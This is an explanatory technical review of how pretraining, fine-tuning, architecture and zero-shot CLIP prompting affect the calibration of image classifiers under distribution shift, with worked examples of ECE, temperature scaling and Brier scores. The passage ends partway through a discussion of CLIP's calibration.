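# How pretraining and fine-tuning affect the calibration of classifiers under distribution shift

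## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes and attaches a probability to that choice. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when people act on the probabilities, for instance in a hospital that sends low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches. Calibration usually gets worse under shift.

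Many current classifiers are trained in two stages. Developers first pretrain a network on a very large general collection of images, sometimes paired with text, and then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Either stage can change how confidence relates to accuracy. The change can differ between in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and shifted data, which have the same classes but a different source or style.

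### From logits to calibration error

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ numbers called logits, one score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.67.

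*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1, the predictions with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. This condition is top-label calibration, because it concerns only the class the model picks. A stricter condition covers every probability in the output, so, for example, 30% of the images given a 0.3 probability of "cat" must be cats. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes both conditions and uses the top-label one because it is more practical.

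No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.80 to check the condition directly. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

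Here is an invented test of 100 images with three bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.125, which some papers write as 12.5%. The high bin holds half of the predictions and contributes 0.09 to the total. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of each error, it doesn't show that this classifier is underconfident in the low bin, where it is right more often than its confidence implies, and overconfident in the other two.

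A reliability diagram shows the direction of miscalibration in each bin. It plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, with one bar per bin, and a perfectly calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal mean overconfidence and bars above it mean underconfidence, so the invented classifier would have one bar above the line and two below. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, and a large gap may come from only a few images. Guo and colleagues put a histogram of confidences above their diagrams.

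### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues brought the subject to wide attention in 2017 by comparing an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They suggested a plausible mechanism but did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing so.

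Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. For example, with $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. One chooses the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled images that the network has not trained on. This is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to an image's correct class. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

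Fitting the single parameter $T$ reduced the ECE, measured with 15 bins, from 16.53% to 1.26% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to fit $T$ and the test images came from the same distribution.

### Test sets for shifted data

Dropping that assumption requires test images that keep the ImageNet classes and change something else. Six collections recur in the research:

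- ImageNet-V2 holds 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons and sculptures.
- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them.
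- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet validation images at five severities; it comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.
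- ObjectNet holds 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took in their homes for Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet.

These tests differ greatly in difficulty. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for the models that Recht and colleagues tried, although nobody had set out to make the images harder. On ObjectNet the drop was 40 to 45%. ImageNet-A's creators also removed any image to which one of their ResNet-50s gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Those networks therefore score close to zero on it by construction, and almost any confidence they express counts as overconfidence. Other ImageNet networks fail on these images too (a DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, against roughly 90% for people), but a very different kind of model has an advantage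 because the images were not filtered against it. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, Minderer and colleagues follow earlier practice and keep only the logits of the 200 classes in the set before applying the softmax. If the model's top class is already among those 200, removing the other 800 cannot lower its confidence in that class.

In all six sets, every scored image has a correct answer among the model's classes. Novel-class detection is a different task, although papers call both "out-of-distribution". Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set for it, ImageNet-O, with 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 classes. A classifier cannot label any of these images correctly, so there is no accuracy to compare with confidence and ECE has no useful meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored models on whether confidence is lower for the unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Low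 confidence on a sketch of a goldfish, by contrast, is a fault if the model nearly always classifies such sketches correctly, so success at one task does not establish success at the other.

### What happened to calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, testing several ways of producing probabilities on images, text and advertising data. For ImageNet, they trained 50-layer ResNets and corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five intensities. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption grew. The median ECE over all the corrupted versions was 0.102 for the plain network, 0.072 after temperature scaling on clean images, and 0.032 for an ensemble of ten independently trained networks. Temperature scaling still helped on ImageNet, but much less than its results on clean data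 would suggest. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the average overconfidence on those images. When accuracy falls more than confidence on blurred images, the fixed temperature cannot correct the additional overconfidence.

The 2017 and 2019 results come mostly from networks trained without large-scale pretraining, and newer models do not always follow them. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that calibration decays more slowly under shift in some newer model families pretrained on large datasets. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent models tend to be underconfident on in-distribution data and move towards good calibration or slight overconfidence on shifted data, while older networks go from overconfident to extremely overconfident.

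However, ECE can fall under shift partly because two errors cancel. Minderer and colleagues also saw ECE improve on more heavily corrupted images in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of networks that is underconfident on clean ImageNet images. Shift generally pushes models towards overconfidence, which offset the initial underconfidence. After temperature scaling on clean images removed that underconfidence, the family's calibration deteriorated with corruption, as it did in the other families. A comparison of ID and shifted ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was overconfident or underconfident before the shift.

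### Why the number of bins matters

Binning biases ECE estimates in two opposite directions. Averaging within a bin lowers the estimate because overconfident and underconfident predictions can offset each other. In the invented example, putting all 100 images in a single bin would give an ECE of 0.085 instead of 0.125, the difference between an average confidence of 0.675 and an accuracy of 0.59. Small samples raise the estimate because the accuracy measured in a bin differs from its true value by chance, and the absolute value counts a difference in either direction as miscalibration.

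Minderer and colleagues showed that the upward bias depends on how accurate the model is. For a bin with $n_i$ predictions, the estimate of the squared gap is too high on average by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the confidence and $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the accuracy in the bin is $a$, the variance of $A$ is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. More accurate models also tend to have confidences that track correctness more closely, so the last term takes more away. The less accurate of two equally well calibrated models will therefore usually look worse, and more so with more bins, since each bin then holds fewer images.

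The number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse a conclusion about calibration. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for ResNets of different sizes and amounts of pretraining, all fine-tuned on ImageNet and then temperature-scaled. The points fell close to a straight line, but whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. One could therefore conclude from the same predictions that more accurate networks are better calibrated or that they are worse calibrated.

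The problem is worse on shifted data, because accuracy is lower there and several of the test sets are small. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images. With that binning, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence stays near 0.5 on every image would, by a normal approximation, have an ECE of about 0.020 on the 40,000 ImageNet images in their evaluation and about 0.046 on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, from chance alone. A difference of two or three hundredths between those sets could therefore be due entirely to sampling noise.

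Some estimators improve on standard binned ECE, but none is perfect. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models whose true calibration error they knew and found that the bias of binned ECE is largest for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of predictions did better than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with sample size. Their own estimator uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. Choosing a recalibration method by this estimator gave the best method for seven of ten networks, compared with three for standard ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can estimate the unbinned error consistently without assumptions about the model or data. Minderer and colleagues advise looking at ECE and accuracy together. Rankings by ECE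 alone changed with the estimator, but the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed.

### Good calibration with useless confidence

Even an exact ECE does not measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. A classifier that is right on 70 of 100 images and always gives a confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence contains no information about which 30 predictions are wrong. Suppose a second classifier, also right on 70 images, gives 0.85 to 60 predictions, of which 57 are correct, and 0.425 to the other 40, of which 13 are correct. Both groups are off by 0.10, so its ECE is 0.10. The second classifier is still the better choice for sending doubtful cases to a human, because 27 of its 30 errors are in the low-confidence group.

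The Brier score registers the difference. In its simplest form it is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one; the multiclass form compares the whole vector of probabilities with the true label. The first classifier scores 0.21 and the second 0.126, where lower is better. Ovadia and colleagues give the standard decomposition:

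$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often each outcome occurs, and is 0.21 for both classifiers. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, which is 0 for the first classifier and 0.01 for the second. Resolution measures how much the accuracy within each group differs from the overall accuracy. It is 0 for the first classifier and about 0.094 for the second, which more than offsets the second's worse calibration.

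Negative log-likelihood, which temperature scaling minimises, also rewards both properties. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is why a model that makes the same prediction for every input can achieve a perfect ECE. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average log-likelihood.

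Temperature scaling does little to improve the ranking of errors by confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) argues that it only moves the threshold at which a user should reject a prediction. This is exactly true with two classes, but with more, the order of predictions can change because confidence after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, a prediction split 0.51 to 0.49 between two classes initially has higher confidence than one with 0.45 on the top class and 0.055 on each of ten others. At $T = 0.5$, the first prediction's confidence rises to 0.52 and the second's to 0.87.

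The Brier score and log-likelihood cannot replace ECE, because both improve when a model becomes more accurate, even if its calibration does not. Because both measures correlated closely with classification error, Minderer and colleagues subtracted the part predictable from error before comparing models.

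## What pretraining does for a classifier that is then fine-tuned

Classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained weights are usually better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, and the few direct comparisons on shifted data suggest the same. Whether pretraining itself is the cause is less clear. Pretrained classifiers also tend to be more accurate and to train for less time on the task's own images, and many use newer architectures and training methods. Any of these differences could affect calibration.

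### Pretraining compared with training from scratch

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) argued in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining improves calibration and other properties that accuracy does not measure. They were responding to a claim from the previous year that pretraining only speeds up training, since a network trained from scratch for long enough reaches the same accuracy.

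The networks were 40-layer Wide ResNets. The researchers pretrained one group for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or for 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet. They trained the other group only on the new task, for 100 epochs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images. Tiny ImageNet has 200 of the ImageNet classes, which the researchers removed from the pretraining images.

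They reported two calibration errors. The mean absolute error is the ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The root mean square (RMS) error squares each bin's gap before averaging, so large gaps count for more:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

The invented three-bin classifier from the previous section, with an ECE of 0.125, has an RMS error of 0.138. In the experiments, pretraining at least halved both errors on every dataset (all values are percentages):

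| Error and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, from scratch | 6.4 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| RMS, pretrained | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute, from scratch | 2.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Mean absolute, pretrained | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The choice of pretraining images made little difference. A classifier pretrained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet had an RMS error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10.

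Some of the remaining error is probably noise. Each bin held 100 predictions, and if the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the measured accuracy is typically off by 4 percentage points. The pretrained networks' RMS errors of 3 to 4% are therefore near the smallest that this method can detect, but noise cannot explain an error of 13.3%.

All these figures come from in-distribution test images. The paper's "out-of-distribution" experiments test novel-class detection. Hendrycks and colleagues showed the networks random noise, textures, scenes and other images outside the known classes, and measured how often an unfamiliar image received lower confidence than a familiar one. Pretraining raised this rate from 91.5% to 94.5% for the CIFAR-10 networks, from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and from 71.8% to 73.9% for Tiny ImageNet. These results cannot show whether confidence matches accuracy on shifted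 images of known classes.

Shorter training, rather than the pretrained weights, could also explain the improvement on ID data. The pretrained networks trained on the task's images for 10 or 20 epochs, and the others for 100. If overconfidence builds up late in training, as Guo and colleagues suggested, a network that stops after 10 epochs should be less overconfident whatever weights it started from. Hendrycks and colleagues argued similarly that networks memorise wrong labels if they train for too long, and that pretraining lets them train for less time.

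The networks trained from scratch also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, while the fine-tuned ones did not. The groups may have differed in accuracy as well. In a related experiment with unequal class sizes, pretraining cut the test error on CIFAR-100 from 47.0% to 33.5% even with the mildest imbalance.

Separating the effect of pretraining from that of training length would require stopping the networks trained from scratch early, or fine-tuning the pretrained ones for 100 epochs. As long as fine-tuning stays short, the distinction may not matter to someone who just wants a calibrated classifier, since pretraining makes the short training possible. But if short training is the real cause, the benefit could disappear with longer fine-tuning.

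### More pretraining data

If pretraining improves calibration, one might expect more of it to help more. Minderer and colleagues tested this as part of their 2021 comparison of 180 models. They used BiT, a family of ResNets that Google had pretrained on three collections of very different sizes, from 1.3 million to 300 million images, an increase they round to 300-fold. All the networks then went through fine-tuning on ImageNet. These are their ECEs on ImageNet after temperature scaling:

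| Pretraining data | Images | BiT, 50 layers | BiT, 101 layers and three times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The smaller network's ECE hardly moved, and the larger network's rose and then fell. Accuracy, by contrast, improved consistently with more data.

The networks with more pretraining data had also trained for longer, so Minderer and colleagues pretrained further BiT models, varying either the number of images or the number of training steps while holding the other constant. The number of images again had little consistent effect. Longer pretraining made calibration slightly worse and accuracy better. In one pair of the larger networks, it raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028 and lowered the classification error from 23.2% to 17.6%. Minderer and colleagues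 also simulated a user who can reject a doubtful prediction for a fixed penalty, and the longer-trained, more accurate network gave that user a lower overall penalty.

A network both pretrained and fine-tuned on ImageNet has seen no additional images, so it is close to a network trained from scratch. Adding hundreds of millions of images left the ECE about the same, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 result if pretraining always improves calibration.

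Two differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. The CIFAR training sets have only 50,000 images, so a network trained on them from scratch has much more to gain from other data. The 2019 figures also come from networks without temperature scaling. If the main effect of pretraining and short fine-tuning is to reduce average overconfidence, temperature scaling would remove most of the advantage of pretraining.

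The kind of pretraining may matter more than the amount. Minderer and colleagues also tested SimCLR, a family of ResNets pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, a related design pretrained to predict the hashtags on social media images. After temperature scaling, both tended to be worse calibrated on ImageNet than BiT models of the same accuracy, even though BiT was pretrained on far fewer labeled images than ResNeXt-WSL, which used billions of hashtags.

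All of these comparisons use ID data. They do not rule out an effect of pretraining data on calibration under shift.

### Model size and architecture

Model size has opposite effects on calibration for in-distribution and shifted data. On ImageNet, larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated. For example, the larger of two Vision Transformers had an ECE of 0.017 and a classification error of 11.8%, compared with 0.010 and 19.4% for the smaller one. But on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, larger models in most families had lower ECE at high severities, especially after temperature scaling. Developers usually scale up models and pretraining data together, so a difference in calibration between a small old network and a large new one may come from size rather than pretraining.

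Minderer and colleagues thought that architecture was a major influence on calibration. Vision Transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixers divide an image into patches and do not rely on convolutions, the small filters that a ResNet slides across an image. Their ECE rose more slowly than that of the other families as the corruption in ImageNet-C became more severe. ViTs were also better calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy on clean images, and neither changing BiT's size nor giving it more pretraining data closed the gap.

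Model size and the amount of pretraining did not explain the difference between the model families, which left architecture as the most obvious remaining explanation. But the families also differ in their training methods, and Minderer and colleagues called the role of architecture speculation.

The calibration advantage of transformers on ImageNet does not carry over to every fine-tuning task. *Beyond Overconfidence* later reported that the convolutional networks ResNet and ConvNeXt were better calibrated than the transformers ViT and BEiT after fine-tuning on each of four types of medical image: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans.

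### Underconfidence in recent models

*Beyond Overconfidence* reports that calibration error can fall under shift, based on three recent models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) that were pretrained on ImageNet-22K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet images, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% but an ECE of 0.094, because it was strongly underconfident. A ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones (ResNet-50, Swin Transformer and ViT).

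Large-scale pretraining is not enough on its own to produce the new pattern. The ViT in the older group was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is essentially the same collection under another name, and its calibration still got worse under shift.

A training choice such as label smoothing can make a classifier's calibration look robust to shift without any change in its pretraining. In label smoothing, the developer trains the network towards, say, 90% probability for the correct class and spreads the other 10% evenly over all the classes. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNets on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed networks had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on how badly corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling on clean images, the networks without smoothing had the lowest ECE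 at every severity. Smoothing had lowered confidence overall, which happened to bring it closer to accuracy at some levels of shift.

*Beyond Overconfidence* does not identify the cause. It lists architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes that only controlled training runs could separate. Models with the same architecture can also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) found that ViTs and their variants tended to be underconfident on in-distribution data, whereas most of the models in the 2021 comparison were slightly overconfident.

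Still, compensating errors may not be the full explanation. After recalibration on clean ImageNet images, the recent models in *Beyond Overconfidence* kept a lower ECE than the older ones even under severe shift. They were also more accurate, which by itself limits how overconfident they could be.

The advantage was specific to the task. When the researchers fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with classification error, as it does for older networks. The architectures were the same, so architecture alone cannot have caused the robustness on ImageNet. *Beyond Overconfidence* attributes it to the training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data. That is plausible, but the skin-lesion experiment also changed the size of the fine-tuning set and the fine-tuning procedure, and either could explain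 why ECE rose with error.

### Pretraining on images from the same field

If similarity between the pretraining data and the task protects calibration, encoders pretrained on satellite images should be well calibrated on satellite tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers froze each encoder and trained only a linear layer on top of it, a method called linear probing. Differences in how fine-tuning alters an encoder therefore cannot affect the result.

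On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite images were no more accurate or better calibrated than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under simulated cloud, haze or sensor damage, they became more overconfident than the photograph encoders. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, the ECE on clean images was 0.023 for the satellite group and 0.024 for the photograph group. At the third grade of cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite group and 0.25 for the photograph group.

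Lehmann and colleagues looked for the reason in the features. Corruption changed the satellite encoders' features less, but those features lost just as much of the information needed to separate the classes. Plausibly, the linear layer still received features resembling those of a clear image and so kept giving high confidence to predictions that were now often wrong.

These results count against a simple rule that more similar pretraining data improves calibration under shift. But they do not isolate the effect of the data, because the satellite encoders also differed from the others in architecture and pretraining task.

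### Direct comparisons on shifted data

The most direct evidence that pretraining helps calibration under shift comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts. Some of the test images came from different hospitals, scanners or camera locations than the training images, and one task moved from photographs to clip art, paintings and sketches. They trained some classifiers from scratch, using six architectures, and made the others by fine-tuning image encoders from four pretrained models, including CLIP. For the medical tasks, they also fine-tuned a fifth, biomedical encoder.

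The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated on shifted data than the networks trained from scratch, by both ECE and Brier score. This advantage held whichever correction the researchers applied after training, even when they gave those networks one of the corrections that worked best under shift. This is stronger evidence than the 2019 comparison, because an advantage that remains after temperature scaling cannot consist only of lower average confidence on in-distribution images.

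Most of the pretrained encoders were larger than most of the networks trained from scratch, so Roschewitz and colleagues also compared two ViTs of the same size. One started from random weights and the other from DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without labels. The pretrained ViT was better calibrated, and among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The researchers concluded that pretraining, not size, explained the improvement. Minderer and colleagues (2021) saw the opposite trend with size under shift, perhaps because nearly all of their large models had extensive pretraining.

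The ViT comparison holds the architecture fixed, but not the accuracy. Suppose that on shifted images a network trained from scratch has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 55%, while a pretrained one has a confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 75%. The pretrained network is overconfident by 10 points instead of 25, even though its confidence is higher. Fine-tuning from pretrained models did improve classification in these experiments, and Minderer and colleagues found that ECE and classification error rise together across shifted datasets in every model family they studied. Higher accuracy could therefore explain much of the calibration gain. Users benefit either way, but the gain would then depend on how much of the extra accuracy carries over to the shift they face.

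The main evidence on how the amount of pretraining affects calibration on shifted data comes from *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Its main improvements come from adding uncertainty-estimation methods to ViTs, but the study also varied model size and the pretraining data. It averaged ECE over six test sets, four with shifted images (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2) and two with the original test images labelled by several people. The average fell as the models grew from 22 million to 87 million and then 325 million parameters. It was also lower for models pretrained on JFT than on the smaller ImageNet-21K.

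This differs from the flat BiT results, but those were for ResNets on ID data after temperature scaling. JFT differs from ImageNet-21K in content as well as size, so the number of images may not be the cause. In *PLEX*, a model's loss on its pretraining data predicted its performance on most later tasks but not its calibration, which suggests that the link between pretraining and calibration is weak. Novel-class detection, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.99 with predictive performance, which is a further reason not to treat the 2019 detection results as evidence about calibration.

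The experiments show that fine-tuned pretrained classifiers often have a lower calibration error on shifted data than classifiers trained from scratch. It is still an inference that pretraining improves confidence itself, apart from raising accuracy and shortening training. Testing this would require comparing networks with and without pretraining, using the same architecture and fine-tuning schedule, on shifted images where they are equally accurate.

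## How zero-shot CLIP models form probabilities and how well calibrated they are

All the classifiers compared so far learned their task from labelled images. A zero-shot classifier instead compares an image with written descriptions of the classes and picks the description that fits best. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. In an early comparison, CLIP was well calibrated given its accuracy. Larger comparisons since then show that whether a CLIP model is well calibrated depends on its training data. They also show that a single correction to a model's confidence usually improves calibration on shifted data too.

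### From matching captions to class probabilities

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into embeddings, lists of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image and its paired text get similar embeddings. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

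Each training step uses a batch of $N$ = 32,768 image-text pairs. The model computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$ in the batch, and has to work out which text belongs to which image. For one image, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of a softmax classifier in which the texts are the classes and the image's own text is the correct one. A second term classifies each text in the same way, with the images as the classes, and the training loss is the average of the two terms. It is called a contrastive loss because it contrasts each correct pair with the wrong pairings in the batch.

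The number $\tau$ is CLIP's temperature. It is needed because cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1. With $\tau = 1$ and 1,000 classes, the model's confidence in the correct class would be below 1% even if the image had a similarity of 1 to that class and −1 to every other class. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ along with the encoders' weights, starting from 0.07. To keep training stable, they prevented $\tau$ from falling below 0.01, which limited the scaling of the similarities to a factor of 100.

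To classify images, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The probability of class $k$ for a given image is then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$. This is the usual softmax with logits $s_k/\tau$. The prompt embeddings take the place of the weights that an ordinary classifier learns for its last layer.

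Suppose there are two classes, "dog" and "cat", and an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the first and 0.25 to the second. At $\tau = 0.01$ the logits are 28 and 25, and the confidence in "dog" is $1/(1 + e^{-3})$, or 0.95. At $\tau = 0.02$ the logits are 14 and 12.5, and the confidence is 0.82. At the starting value of 0.07, the confidence is 0.61. The prediction is "dog" each time, so the classifier's accuracy does not indicate which temperature is right.

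Temperature scaling works on CLIP as it does on any other classifier. Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as replacing $\tau$ with $\tau T$. Raising $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.02 in the example is temperature scaling with $T = 2$.

### Why the learned temperature need not suit a classification task

CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ while matching texts to images within a batch, which differs from classification. Most of the 32,767 wrong texts for an image are unrelated to it, whereas a classifier may have to distinguish dozens of dog breeds. Internet captions are also noisy. Some barely describe their image, and some describe other images in the batch equally well, although the loss counts those matches as wrong. Sun and Li (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Learnable SoftMax Temperature*, argue that the temperature is crucial for handling such noisy pairs. A temperature that helps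 with noisy captions won't necessarily give the right confidence on clean photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

The limit on $\tau$, which was set to keep training stable, may also affect how confident CLIP is, if training pushed $\tau$ up to it. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, give 100 as the standard multiplier for CLIP's similarities, which is exactly the largest value that Radford and colleagues allowed.

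The number of classes also changes confidence. In the table below, the first two classes keep their similarities of 0.28 and 0.25, and every added class has a similarity of 0.20.

| Classes | Confidence at τ = 0.01 | Confidence at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Each added class matches the image poorly, but together the added classes take a large share of the probability, and far more at the higher temperature. This lowers the model's confidence. A longer list also gives the model more chances to be wrong, so the model stays calibrated if its accuracy falls as much as its confidence.

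The wording of the prompts affects CLIP's predictions because it changes the text embeddings. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Radford and colleagues found that writing "A photo of a" before the name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts per class added another 3.5 points. If a new wording raises all the similarities equally, the probabilities stay the same, since the softmax depends only on differences. But at $\tau = 0.01$, a small change in a difference has a large effect. Narrowing the gap between the similarities for "dog" and "cat" from 0.03 to 0.02 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.88, and widening it to 0.04 raises the confidence to 0.98.

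Averaging prompts can also raise confidence slightly, because the average of several embeddings of length 1 that point in slightly different directions is shorter than 1, and the cosine formula divides by that length. If the averaged embeddings have length 0.9 for both classes, an average gap of 0.03 between the classes' cosine similarities across the individual prompts becomes 0.033, and the confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.97.

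### Calibration depends on the training data

In a 2021 comparison of 180 models, Minderer and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy" on ImageNet. Every other model had trained on ImageNet labels, while CLIP worked only from the class names. The qualification about accuracy is needed because less accurate models tend to have a higher measured ECE, and zero-shot CLIP was less accurate than the best fine-tuned models. They tested only two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder and one with a small Vision Transformer. OpenAI trained both on the same 400 million image-text pairs, a private collection called WIT (WebImageText).

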